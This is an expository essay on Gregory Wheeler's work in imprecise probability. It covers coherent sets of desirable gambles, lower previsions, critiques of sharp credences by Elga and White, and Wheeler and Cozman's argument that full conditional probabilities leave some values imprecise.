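# Gregory Wheeler on coherent choice, desirable gambles and full conditional probabilities

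## From single fair prices to sets of desirable gambles

Imprecise probability is the study of mathematical models of uncertainty that do not assign one exact number to every event. In the standard Bayesian theory, a rational person has a degree of belief in each proposition under consideration, and these degrees obey the laws of probability. Critics find this too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the probability that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems reasonable, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would not be. An imprecise model may replace the number with an interval, a set of probability distributions, or a list of the bets that the person would take.

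Gregory Wheeler, a professor of philosophy and computer science at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, has worked on such models for most of his career. He came to the subject through Henry Kyburg, his doctoral supervisor at the University of Rochester, and Kyburg's former student Teddy Seidenfeld. His essay *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* is a tutorial for newcomers, published in *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 2022 volume in Seidenfeld's honour that Wheeler edited with Augustin and Cozman. In it he builds the theory up from the older idea that having a degree of belief means being committed to trading at certain prices.

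### One price, then two

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti set out the idea in 1937. A gamble is a function that assigns a gain or loss to each possible state of the world. The simplest kind pays 1 euro if some proposition is true and nothing otherwise. De Finetti asked for a person's fair price for a gamble, the price at which they would buy it as readily as sell it. Someone whose fair price for the 1-euro bet is 70 cents values the bet the same as a certain 70 cents, and their degree of belief in the proposition is 0.70.

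An opponent now chooses the side of the trade and its size. A person whose price for the gamble X is μ must accept c(X − μ) for any constant c, where a positive c means buying X and a negative c means selling it. Suppose the person also names 0.40 for a 1-euro bet that the same proposition is false. The opponent sells the person both bets for 1.10 in total. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person loses 10 cents whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a person's prices are free of such sure losses if and only if they satisfy the axioms of finitely additive probability, in which probabilities add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events. The single fair price is called a linear prevision, and it equals the gamble's expected value under one probability.

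A fair price commits a person to buy at anything below it and to sell at anything above it. C.A.B. Smith in 1961, and independently Peter Williams in the 1970s, allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. A person might buy the 1-euro bet at any price up to 0.30 and sell it at any price from 0.70, with no obligation to do either in between. Wheeler adds that having no obligation to trade doesn't oblige a person to abstain. The two prices come from comparing the bet with not trading, so the person may buy at 0.50 if the only alternative is worse in every state. Wheeler also concludes that such an agent must avoid sure loss but is "permitted to forgo a sure gain", which matters for the later dispute.

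Peter Walley's 1991 treatise extended the two prices from bets on propositions to all bounded gambles, that is, gambles whose gains and losses have a limit. The lower prevision of a gamble f, written L(f) here, is the highest price at which the agent would buy it. (Strictly it is a supremum, a ceiling that acceptable prices approach and may not reach.) The upper prevision U(f) is the lowest price at which the agent would sell. Selling f for μ is the same transaction as buying −f for −μ, so U(f) = −L(−f), and one of the two functions is enough. Lower previsions are coherent when they meet three conditions:

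- L(f) is at least the worst payoff of f.
- L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).
- L(λf) = λL(f) for every positive number λ.

De Finetti's theory is the special case in which the second condition is an equality. The inequality allows the agent to pay more for two gambles together than the sum of their separate prices when the gambles hedge each other. In the example above, the agent would pay up to 0.30 euros for the bet on the proposition and, since the selling price is 0.70, also up to 0.30 for the bet against it, a total of 0.60. Together the bets pay 1 euro whatever happens, so the agent would pay up to 1 euro for the pair.

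### Why probabilities of events are not enough

A more familiar way to represent the same material is with a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions (convex meaning that every weighted average of two members is also a member). The lower prevision of a gamble is its lowest expected value over the set, and the upper prevision is its highest. Summarising such a set by the lower and upper probability of each event can lose information, as in Wheeler's soup can example.

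Someone flips a soup can, which may land topside up (heads), on its side, or topside down (tails). Consider six distributions over these outcomes and the expected value each gives to a gamble that pays 1 if the can lands on its side and −1 if it lands tails.

| Distribution | Heads | Side | Tails | Side minus tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| p2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
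| p3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| p4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| p5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| p6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

One credal set has all six as its corners, and a smaller one has only p2, p4 and p6. Both sets give heads and tails each a range from 0.15 to 0.50, and side a range from 0.25 to 0.60. With three outcomes, every other non-trivial event is the complement of one of these, so the two sets agree on the bounds for every event. Yet the upper prevision of "side minus tails" is 0.45 on the larger set and 0.35 on the smaller, because p3 belongs only to the larger one. If offered 0.40 for that gamble, an agent with the smaller set would sell it, but an agent with the larger set would not be obliged to.

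Ordinary opinions can have this form. "E is at least as probable as F" translates into accepting a gamble that pays 1 if E and loses 1 if F, and lower probabilities of single events cannot express it. This problem does not arise in a precise model, because the probabilities of events determine the expected value of every gamble. The limitation of lower probabilities is why Wheeler can write that probability "is not fundamental to imprecise probability models". He compares the step to the one from propositional to first-order logic, where the older system survives as a special case but some of its methods, such as truth tables, do not carry over.

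Lower previsions, too, lose information, because they cannot distinguish an agent who strictly prefers a gamble to the status quo from one who is merely not opposed to it. This distinction becomes important when an agent conditions on an event of probability zero. Wheeler therefore treats the set of gambles that the agent accepts as basic. In a separate discussion of updating, Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, credits progress in simplifying coherent inference to no longer treating sets of probabilities as basic.

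### Four axioms for desirable gambles

A gamble is desirable, or acceptable, to an agent who is disposed to take it rather than keep the status quo. Let D be the set of all such gambles. Wheeler calls D coherent when it satisfies four axioms, which he takes from a textbook by Matthias Troffaes and Gert de Cooman and which descend from Williams and Walley:

- **Avoid partial loss.** If f never gains and somewhere loses, f is not in D.
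- **Accept partial gain.** If f never loses, f is in D.
- **Positive scaling.** If f is in D, so is λf for every positive number λ.
- **Combination.** If f and g are in D, so is f + g.

Avoiding partial loss and accepting partial gain are conditions of rationality. They hold for any agent, whatever its beliefs, because they concern gambles whose merits do not depend on which state is likelier. Scaling and combination are closure conditions, which extend acceptance from gambles already in D to new ones, much as rules of inference extend belief from premises to conclusions. Each gamble on three outcomes is a point in three-dimensional space. Scaling extends an accepted point into a ray from the origin, and combination fills the space between rays to make a convex cone. Both closure conditions assume linear utility (the value of a reward grows in proportion to its size), which Wheeler relaxes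 in other papers.

In practice, an agent starts with a few gambles that seem acceptable on reflection, rather than a whole cone, and first checks them for consistency. The assessments f₁, …, fₙ are consistent if no non-negative weights α₁, …, αₙ make α₁f₁ + … + αₙfₙ a partial loss. Two gambles can each pass this test alone but fail it together. For example, suppose one gamble pays (1, −1, −2) and another pays (−2, −1, 1), with payoffs listed in the order heads, side, tails. Each gains in one state, but their sum is (−1, −2, −1), which loses in every state, so no coherent set can contain both.

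The agent must then withdraw something. It may even withdraw everything and fall back on the vacuous model, which contains only gambles that cannot lose and gives every outcome a lower probability of zero. Wheeler regards this as a coherent position and holds that the agent has no duty to say more. At the opposite extreme, D is so large that, for every gamble f, the agent accepts f or −f or both. D is then a half-space bounded by a plane through the origin, and each gamble's buying and selling prices are equal. These are de Finetti's linear previsions, the coherent models that commit the agent to the most.

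If the assessments are consistent, the agent can close them under the axioms. The result is their natural extension, the smallest coherent set that contains them. It consists of exactly the gambles to which the agent is already committed.

### One inference in full

Wheeler's example of a consistent start has three accepted gambles on the soup can.

| Gamble | Heads | Side | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
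| f | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| e | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| g | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

They are consistent. If each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3, f, e and g all have positive expected value, and so does any combination of them with non-negative weights that are not all zero. A partial loss would have negative expected value, so no such combination can be a partial loss.

Wheeler draws the cone that these gambles generate but does not compute prices from it. The prices follow by arithmetic, including what the agent must pay for a plain bet on heads, even though none of the three gambles is such a bet.

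Buying a 1-euro bet on heads at price μ is the gamble (1 − μ, −μ, −μ), and the task is to find the largest μ for which the natural extension contains it. Start with 20/31 of a unit of f, which is acceptable by scaling and comes to (26/31, −10/31, −5/31). Add the gamble (0, 5/31, 0), which is acceptable because it never loses. By combination the sum is acceptable:

(26/31, −5/31, −5/31).

This is exactly the purchase of the bet for 5/31 of a euro, about 16 cents.

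No price above 5/31 for heads follows from e, f and g. Under the distribution (5/31, 0, 26/31), f has an expected value of zero, and e and g have positive expected values. Every gamble in the natural extension is a sum of non-negative multiples of these three plus a gamble that cannot lose, so none has a negative expected value under that distribution. Buying heads for more than 5/31 would have a negative expected value, so it is not in the natural extension. The lower prevision of heads, which for a 1-euro bet is the same as its lower probability, is therefore 5/31.

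For the selling price, combine 6/11 of a unit of e with 2/11 of a unit of g:

(−3/11, 9/11, 6/11) + (0, −1/11, 2/11) = (−3/11, 8/11, 8/11).

An agent who receives 8/11 of a euro and owes 1 euro if the can lands heads has these payoffs, so the agent must be willing to sell at 8/11, about 73 cents. A lower selling price does not follow, because the distribution (8/11, 2/11, 1/11) gives e and g an expected value of zero and f a positive one.

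The three judgments thus commit the agent to a probability of heads between about 0.16 and 0.73. The interval is this wide because the agent has made so few judgments. Another judgment might narrow it, but the axioms alone do not.

### Coherence as a guide to life

The philosopher Daniel Garber described two ways of understanding Bayesian theory, as a thought police that punishes incoherent opinions or as a blueprint for an ideal learning machine. Wheeler thinks both leave out the theory's most useful part, which is helping people construct their judgments. He argues that people do this when someone asks for a judgment or when they have to decide, rather than carrying finished probabilities in their heads. The axioms of accepting partial gain, scaling and combination can help by serving as production rules, which derive the consequences of the few gambles an agent has considered. If a consequence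 is unwelcome, the agent can revise their judgments before any money changes hands.

The same view makes him suspicious of philosophers who treat degrees of belief as quantities already present in the mind. He likens them to the nineteenth-century followers of Jeremy Bentham, who took pleasure and pain to be numbers but could not measure them. The view also explains his answer to the objection that a credal set would require a person to hold infinitely many opinions at once. He answers that the person supplies a few assessments, and the closure conditions determine what follows from them.

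The essay ends by amending Bishop Butler's saying that probability is the very guide to life: "Mathematical probability is not the very guide to life. Coherence is." The essay gives good support for treating coherence as more basic, since it shows that probabilities are a special case of coherent commitments. The claim about guidance is more modest than it sounds, because coherence mainly helps an agent organise judgments it already has. The consistency check can show that two gambles clash without indicating which to give up, and an agent that accepts only gambles that might gain and cannot lose passes it perfectly.

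### The case for sharp credences

Some philosophers hold that a perfectly rational agent would never be in the position of the soup-can bettor, with a gap between its buying and selling prices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, grants that the opposite view has great initial appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag, and no precise probability seems right for the next object's being toothpaste. His objection concerns action. Let H be any proposition on which the agent's probability runs from 10% to 80%. The agent learns that it will receive two offers in quick succession, and its opinion about H will not change in between:

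- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain. An agent with a precise probability never refuses both, since A has positive expected value whenever the probability of H is below 60% and B does whenever it is above 40%. For the imprecise agent, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so each bet seems optional and refusing both seems permissible, which Elga finds absurd.

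He also argues that two obvious repairs fail. The first requires the agent to bet as if its probability were the midpoint, 45%. A ticket worth $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, and imprecise probabilities were meant to avoid such exactness. The second requires an agent that refuses A to take B. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers B, her prospects are the same whether or not she turned down A, so what is rational for her must be the same in both cases.

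Wheeler replies briefly that critics of imprecise probability, such as Elga and Roger White, rely on reasoning that is valid for precise probabilities but invalid for imprecise ones. The axioms show how this applies to Elga's case. With a linear prevision, the prices of A and B must add up to the price of the pair, which is $5, so at least one of them is positive. With lower previsions, the price of the pair can be higher than the sum of the two prices. The imprecise agent does accept A and B as a package, because the package cannot lose. The combination axiom requires an agent who accepts each gamble to accept them together, but no axiom requires an agent who accepts them together to accept either one alone.

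So the agent is not incoherent in Wheeler's sense. But this does not quite answer Elga, whose main premise is a norm about sequences of choices, not a slip in arithmetic. Under that norm, an agent that can foresee the whole sequence should not end up with nothing when it could have had $5 for certain. Wheeler rejects the norm when he permits an agent to forgo a sure gain, and he gives little argument for doing so.

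Wheeler refers readers to Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* for the details. Chandler finds a gap in Elga's reasoning. Elga assesses A on its own, but an agent that knows B is coming should take into account what it will do next. Suppose it ranks options by their lowest expected value. After taking A, it would also take B and guarantee itself the $5, and it can foresee this when offered A. Chandler proves that such an agent always takes at least one of the bets, provided it can rely on its own memory, self-knowledge and future rationality. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument fails against this rule, but noted that an agent following it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. More permissive rules still allow an agent to refuse both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and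 Steele (2014) defend the imprecise agent's ability to make reasonable sequences of decisions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they regard rules that merely permit refusing both bets as legitimate. Elga's original conclusion that no acceptable rule is available is therefore too strong, but whether refusing both bets is irrational remains in dispute.

White's argument, also from 2010, is about learning. Suppose you know nothing about a proposition X. Someone who knows the answer writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, hides which side is which, and tosses it. The coin lands with "X" showing. Your probability for heads was exactly 1/2 before the toss, but now it ranges from 0 to 1, as it would have if "not-X" had come up. White thinks this shows a defect, because an agent that knows its opinion will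 widen whatever it sees should apparently hold the wider opinion already. This relies on the principle, known as Reflection, that present opinions should match expected future ones.

Wheeler's diagnosis fits better here. The probability of heads given that "X" is showing equals the prior probability of X, so seeing "X" is irrelevant to heads only if that prior is exactly 1/2. An agent with no definite opinion about X cannot assume this, yet the puzzle depends on the impression that seeing "X" has no bearing on heads. *Demystifying Dilation* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2014) traces the most sensational examples of such widening either to this sort of fallacious reasoning or to badly constructed models. *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2019) gives an extreme counterexample to their earlier mathematical characterisation of dilation, together with a minor repair.

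The appeal to Reflection is harder to answer. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that the standard account of imprecise credences, combined with Reflection, can lead to inconsistent beliefs in White's case, so its defenders must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or admit that the rational credences in the case are precise. The encyclopedia entry suggests a reply. The two possible observations leave the agent with the same interval for heads but different sets of distributions, so the agent does not know in advance which state of opinion it will be in.

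## Why full conditional probabilities leave some values imprecise

Elga and White think that a rational agent's probabilities should be precise. *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities* (Wheeler and Cozman, *Synthese*, 2021) raises a difficulty for this view from within the precise theory. Strict Bayesians hold that any imprecision in a probability only reflects assessments not yet made. Many of them also take conditional probability as basic and treat unconditional probability as a special case. Wheeler and Cozman argue that these two positions are hard to reconcile, because an agent can make every assessment that would normally complete a model and still have no definite value for some probabilities.

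### Conditions with probability zero

Textbooks define the probability of A given B as the ratio P(A and B)/P(B). This ratio is undefined when P(B) is zero, but the conditional probability often still seems to have a value. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) collects such cases. In one, a point is chosen at random from the surface of a spherical Earth. The probability that it is on the equator is zero, because the equator has no area. But given that it is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2.

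Zeros also turn up in finite cases. Someone who learns that a die landed odd and updates in the standard way gives probability zero to its having landed even. The probability of "even" given "even" should still be 1, but the ratio is 0/0. Some philosophers would avoid the problem by reserving probability zero for impossibilities, but Hájek replies that ordinary updating breaks that rule whenever someone learns something. Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, had a more elaborate definition of conditional probability that yields 1/2 for the equator. Hájek argues that it also fails when the unconditional probabilities it relies on are vague or undefined. He concludes that conditional probability should be treated as basic, and that the ratio constrains it only when both terms are definite and the denominator is positive.

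The idea is older than Hájek's paper. In 1921 Keynes treated probability as a relation between two propositions, de Finetti declared that every probability is conditional, and Rényi published axioms for conditional probability in 1955. Popper wanted a conditional probability to exist in either direction, A given B as well as B given A, even if one of the two has probability zero. Economists have a practical reason to want this, since players in a game must sometimes reason about moves that have probability zero.

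Wheeler and Cozman use the version that Lester Dubins gave in 1975. A full conditional probability assigns a number P(G | H) to every event G and every non-empty event H, subject to four axioms:

- P(H | H) = 1.
- P(G | H) is never negative.
- P(G₁ or G₂ | H) = P(G₁ | H) + P(G₂ | H) if G₁ and G₂ exclude each other.
- P(G₁ and G₂ | H) = P(G₁ | G₂ and H) × P(G₂ | H) if G₂ and H can occur together.

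The fourth axiom is the ratio formula in multiplied form. *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2016) explains that it connects conditional and unconditional probabilities without defining one by the other. When P(G₂ | H) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the value of P(G₁ | G₂ and H). The axiom then does not constrain that value, which causes the imprecision in Wheeler and Cozman's examples.

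*Concentration Inequalities and Laws of Large Numbers under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2008) notes that, on infinite spaces, Dubins's axioms may be impossible to satisfy alongside Kolmogorov's requirement that probabilities add up over infinite sequences of events. Wheeler and Cozman keep to finite spaces, where this conflict does not arise.

On a finite space, a full conditional probability amounts to a stack of ordinary distributions. Layer 0 contains the states with positive probability. Conditioning on the remaining states gives a new distribution, and layer 1 contains the states that now have positive probability. This process repeats until no states remain. P(G | H) is the probability of G ∩ H divided by the probability of H, both taken from the first layer that contains a state in H. The number of that layer also measures how remote H is. *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting* points out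 that these numbers have the same formal properties as ranking functions, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's tool for modelling plain belief and its revision.

### Coins with painted edges

Suppose a fair coin has half its edge painted amber and half blue. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2, and each edge colour has probability zero. Given that the coin lands on its edge, each colour has probability 1/2. Heads and tails make up layer 0, amber and blue make up layer 1, and together the two layers determine every conditional probability.

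A second toss then uses a coin that depends on the first result. After heads, the second coin's edge is one-third amber and two-thirds blue, and after tails these proportions are reversed. If the first coin lands on its edge, the second is exactly like the first. The agent has therefore assessed the second toss completely, including the colours, for every first result. In the ordinary theory, a distribution for the first toss and conditional distributions for the second determine every probability about the pair.

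Suppose exactly one of the two tosses landed on its edge. Wheeler and Cozman show that the probability that the first landed heads and the second landed on blue can then be anything from 0 to 2/3. In one of their models, layer 1 contains the cases where the first coin lands on its edge and the second on a face, and layer 2 contains the reverse cases. Given exactly one edge, only layer 1 counts, so the probability is 0. In another model, layer 1 contains only heads followed by an edge, so the probability is the blue share of that edge, 2/3.

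Small positive probabilities make the reason visible. Let a be the probability that the first coin lands on its edge, b the same for the coin tossed after heads, and c for the coin tossed after tails. Heads followed by blue has probability close to 1/2 × b × 2/3, or b/3. Exactly one edge has probability close to a + (b + c)/2. As a, b and c shrink, the answer approaches

(b/3) / (a + (b + c)/2).

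| How the edge probabilities compare | Limit |
|---|---|
| a far larger than b and c | 0 |
| c far larger than a and b | 0 |
| a = b = c | 1/6 |
| b = c, both far larger than a | 1/3 |
| b far larger than a and c | 2/3 |

The agent's assessments set all three probabilities to zero and fix none of the ratios between them. Hájek describes a similar effect on the equator. Trying to recover the 1/2 by shrinking a strip around the equator gives a larger number if the strip is always wider in the west.

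Wheeler and Cozman also describe a family of three-layer models in which layer 1 contains every outcome with exactly one coin on its edge. The number α is the share of that layer in which the second coin is the one on its edge. Their 2020 preprint states the answer for this family as 2α/3, but its table gives α/3. This error does not affect the range, because the models already described give both of its endpoints.

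Specialists already knew that such assessments can be incomplete. In *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability*, Petturiti and Vantaggi (2017) note that a prior and a family of conditional probabilities extend to a full conditional probability, generally in more than one way, and they derive a formula for the bounds. Wheeler and Cozman use this fact to argue against strict Bayesianism, which is their addition.

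### Three confident experts

Wheeler and Cozman use their second example to test whether judgments of independence would remove the imprecision. It adapts a 2011 model by Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann of how one scientific theory reduces to another, as chemistry might to atomic physics. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables are independent given which others. It contains a chemical claim, a physical claim and three pieces of evidence. A bears on the chemical claim, C on the physical claim, and B on both. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues kept every probability strictly between 0 and 1 to avoid "technical complications". Wheeler and Cozman show what those complications are, and note that Hartmann has elsewhere argued for taking conditional probability as basic.

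A chemical claim and a physical claim each have probability 1/2. Three completely confident experts then report that A is true exactly when the chemical claim is, C exactly when the physical claim is, and B exactly when both are. The agent observes that A and C are true and B is false. According to the experts, this outcome has probability zero, because A and C together imply both claims and therefore B. How probable is the chemical claim now?

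Give the three experts small error rates e_A, e_B and e_C. The observation needs at least one error, and two errors together are negligible. If only B's expert is wrong, both claims are true. If only C's is wrong, the chemical claim is true and the physical one false, and if only A's is wrong, it is the other way round. The probability of the chemical claim therefore approaches

(e_B + e_C) / (e_A + e_B + e_C).

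| e_A | e_B | e_C | Limit as ε shrinks to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε⁴ | ε² | ε | 1 |
| ε | ε⁴ | ε² | 0 |
| ε | ε² | ε | 1/2 |
| ε | ε | ε | 2/3 |

The first three rows use Wheeler and Cozman's error rates. In their preprint's joint tables, B follows from either claim instead of from both, which contradicts the stated assessments but doesn't change these three limits. Other error rates give every other value between 0 and 1.

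Independence can be defined in several ways once probabilities can be zero, and Wheeler and Cozman test four. Epistemic independence, which they take from Walley, requires that learning either variable leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. This is rather weak, since two tosses of the first coin can satisfy it even though their edge colours are correlated when both land on edge. Hammond's concept rules this out by requiring that learning one variable still makes no difference to the other after the agent has learned something about that other variable, such as that the coin is on its edge. Kohlberg and Reny require the full conditional probability to be the limit of positive distributions in which the variables are independent in the ordinary sense.

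None of these three concepts can settle the value, because it depends on how large the errors are relative to one another, and independence governs only how they combine. For every positive ε, the network with error rates satisfies all its independence conditions exactly, so Kohlberg and Reny's requirement holds by construction. The other two concepts require equalities between conditional probabilities, and equalities that hold for every positive ε also hold in the limit.

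Layer independence, the fourth concept, is stricter. It requires the layer numbers of independent results to add and their probabilities to multiply within each layer. This rules out the model in the third row. If both claims are false, one layer of that model contains just two states, one in which only B's expert is wrong and one in which the experts on A and C are both wrong. The errors in that layer are therefore perfectly correlated. But the models that give 1 and 0 both satisfy layer independence, so the value is still not unique.

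### Can the agent just add assessments?

A strict Bayesian can accept all this mathematics and still object that the agent should settle on precise values where it leaves them imprecise. The paper seems to have drawn no direct reply in print, and PhilArchive lists no works citing it, so this is mainly an objection that Wheeler and Cozman anticipate.

The dispute is partly about words. Walley uses "imprecision" for mathematical properties, such as the lack of a unique value, and "indeterminacy" for a kind of uncertainty in the agent's beliefs. According to Isaac Levi, an agent whose probability is imprecise is obliged to settle on a precise one before choosing, but an agent whose probability is indeterminate is not. Strict Bayesians accept that some values have not yet been specified, but they reject indeterminacy in either sense. De Finetti and Savage wrote in 1962 that apparent vagueness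 in probabilities "should not be regarded as something qualitatively different from uncertainty in any quantities".

Wheeler and Cozman first object that the extra assessments are of the wrong kind. In an ordinary model, we calculate the probability of heads and then blue, given exactly one edge. A theory that requires the agent to supply this probability as a premise changes what counts as a complete model. This is true, but a strict Bayesian only has to hold that the agent has such a number, however it is elicited.

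The missing judgment is easy to make in the coin example. The coins differ only in their paint, so it is natural to treat them as equally likely to land on edge, which gives 1/6. Wheeler and Cozman doubt that any symmetry principle could pick out a value, because the possible models differ in both the number and the order of their layers. This is a good objection to a principle that works on layers, but it does not apply to a comparison between coins, which the agent can make before building any model.

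Their doubt about mechanical rules is better founded. *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (2021) avoids conditions of probability zero by mixing a tiny uniform distribution over the zero-probability states into the agent's initial beliefs, pending a more sophisticated treatment. For the two coins, this makes the eight ways of getting exactly one edge equally likely, so the answer is 1/8. But it also makes blue as likely as amber after heads, although two-thirds of that edge is blue, so the rule gets its precise answer by overriding an assessment the agent made.

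Their other answer to the strict Bayesian concerns the experts. Because layer independence eliminates the model that gives 1/2, Wheeler and Cozman conclude that it eliminates the value 1/2. A strict Bayesian who accepts layer independence would then have to lean one way or the other about the chemical claim, with no option of even odds. This does not follow, since another model might give the same value, and in fact one does. Suppose the error rates depend on whether the chemical claim is true:

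| Error rate | Chemical claim true | Chemical claim false |
|---|---|---|
| A | ε² | ε |
| B | ε | ε² |
| C | ε⁴ | ε⁴ |

The two leading explanations of the observation are now that B's expert erred and both claims were true, or that A's expert erred and only the physical claim was true. Both have probabilities of order ε, and the answer is 1/2. The model also satisfies layer independence. In each column the exponents are 1, 2 and 4 in some order, and no two combinations of these have the same sum. Once we know whether each claim is true, each layer therefore contains exactly one pattern of errors, so errors cannot be correlated within a layer. The network's other independence conditions also hold within the layers. If A's error rate in the right-hand column is kε instead of ε, the answer is 1/(1 + k), so it can take any value strictly between 0 and 1, depending on k.

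The exclusion does hold if each expert's error rate is the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. A value strictly between 0 and 1 then requires A's error rate to be of the same order as B's or C's, which layer independence rules out. But there is no reason to assume that each expert has a single error rate, since many tests give false positives more often than false negatives, or the reverse.

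So the second answer fails as stated, and the case for indeterminacy has to rest on something simpler. An agent who took all three experts to be infallible may have no grounds for judging which of them is more likely to have erred, and an interval from 0 to 1 accurately describes this situation. A strict Bayesian will still insist that the agent could name a number if pressed. The two examples don't refute this, but they do show that the number would be a new judgment, not a consequence of earlier ones. An agent who would rather not make that judgment can work out bounds from the earlier judgments instead. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig's *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments* gives methods for finding what a finite set of such assessments implies about new events, a problem that George Boole posed in 1854.

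### Conditioning a set of distributions

Wheeler and Cozman close by considering the reverse case, in which an agent already represents its uncertainty with a credal set. An event can have probability zero under some members of the set and a large probability under others, so conditioning events with a lower probability of zero are common.

In their example, someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from urn 1 if it lands heads or urn 2 if it lands tails. The agent considers three distributions possible. Each cell gives two joint probabilities, first for the colour and heads (urn 1), then for the colour and tails (urn 2).

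| Distribution | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/6 |
| Second | 1/6, 1/3 | 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/6 |
| Third | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/6 | 0, 0 |

The agent hears only the colour and wants the probability of heads. Every colour has a lower probability of zero. Girón and Ríos leave conditional probabilities undefined in such cases, so under their theory the agent has no answer, whichever colour it hears.

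One remedy is to discard the distributions that give the observed colour probability zero and condition the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the standard assumption about updating sets of probabilities. Here it makes the probability of heads exactly 1/3 after red, exactly 2/3 after blue, and between 1/3 and 2/3 after green. Wheeler and Cozman object that it treats conditional probability as merely derived, just as the ratio definition does. It also discards members of the set that helped determine the range of the agent's opinion, and the agent may be unable to recover that information from the conditional bounds.

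They prefer to make every member of the set a full conditional probability. Each member then has a value for heads given red, including the one that gives red probability zero, and the lower conditional probability is the lowest of these values. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) similarly represents a credal network by a set of full conditional probabilities, because the network's local assessments do not always determine a single one.

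The urn example also shows a drawback that Wheeler and Cozman do not discuss. The example does not fix the probability of heads given red under the first distribution. If the agent leaves it open, the interval for heads after red runs from 0 to 1, whereas discarding that distribution gave exactly 1/3. If the agent judges it to be 1/2, because the coin is fair and neither urn contains red balls, the interval runs from 1/3 to 1/2.

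## Updating and choosing with imprecise probabilities

As the urn example showed, two agents with the same credal set can reach different conclusions from the same observation because they condition differently. This also happens when no probability is zero. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) compared three updating rules and concluded that users of imprecise probability must "accept intrinsic contradictions". In *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* (2021), one of several comments published with the article in *Statistical Science*, Wheeler objected that this conclusion makes the theory look less sound than it is.

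### Three prisoners and three rules

Gong and Meng illustrate the rules with an old puzzle. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, will receive parole, and each has the same chance. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C has the parole, the guard had to name B. If A has it, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let δ be the probability that he names B in that case. A's probability of living is then δ/(1 + δ), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

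- The **generalized Bayes rule** conditions every distribution in the set, so A's probability of living runs from 0 to 1/2.
- **Dempster's rule** divides the highest probability of "A lives and the guard names B", 1/3, by the highest probability of "the guard names B", 2/3. This gives an upper probability of 1/2. The same calculation for A's death gives 1/2 too, so A's probability of living is exactly 1/2.
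- The **Geometric rule** uses the lowest probabilities instead, and A's probability of living is exactly 0.

The results are the same if the guard names C. Under Dempster's rule, A's probability of living rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says, which exposes A to a sure loss. Before the guard speaks, A would sell a 1-euro bet on his own survival for 40 cents. Afterwards he would buy it back for 45 cents, losing 5 cents in every case. Gong and Meng trace the mistake to A's hidden assumption that the guard was bound to give whichever name he gave, which cannot be true of both B and C.

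They also prove that the generalized Bayes rule never produces a sure loss of this kind. They emphasise that the other two rules contradict each other, since if learning whether some event occurred is certain to widen an interval under one, it is certain to narrow that interval under the other.

Wheeler replies that in the theory of lower previsions "coherence preservation under inference is inviolable". If avoiding sure loss is a basic principle, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule are ruled out, except in special cases where they are harmless. This is a good answer to the clash between the two rules, since their disagreement hardly matters if an agent should use neither. But the answer requires reading lower probabilities as betting prices, whereas Gong and Meng also treat them as summaries of an incompletely specified model. Wheeler sides with Walley, who argued that the betting interpretation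 can serve both purposes.

### Bets that are called off

The rule that remains has a simple meaning in terms of bets. Suppose an agent buys a gamble f at price μ on the understanding that the seller will cancel the trade and refund the money unless event G occurs. If G stands for 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the agent has accepted the gamble G(f − μ). The conditional lower prevision L(f | G) is the highest price at which the agent would accept such a deal. When G has a positive lower probability, this price is the only μ that satisfies

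L(G(f − μ)) = 0.

This equation is the generalized Bayes rule. For an agent with a single probability, it gives the ordinary conditional expectation, which is the expected value of Gf divided by the probability of G.

The equation does not use a set of probabilities. An agent can also update its desirable gambles directly. After learning G, it accepts f if it previously accepted Gf, the gamble that pays f when G occurs and nothing otherwise. This works even when G has probability zero, which is the main reason Wheeler calls sets of probabilities "derivable or dispensable". He blames much of the old difficulty of coherent inference on tying conditional prices to such sets.

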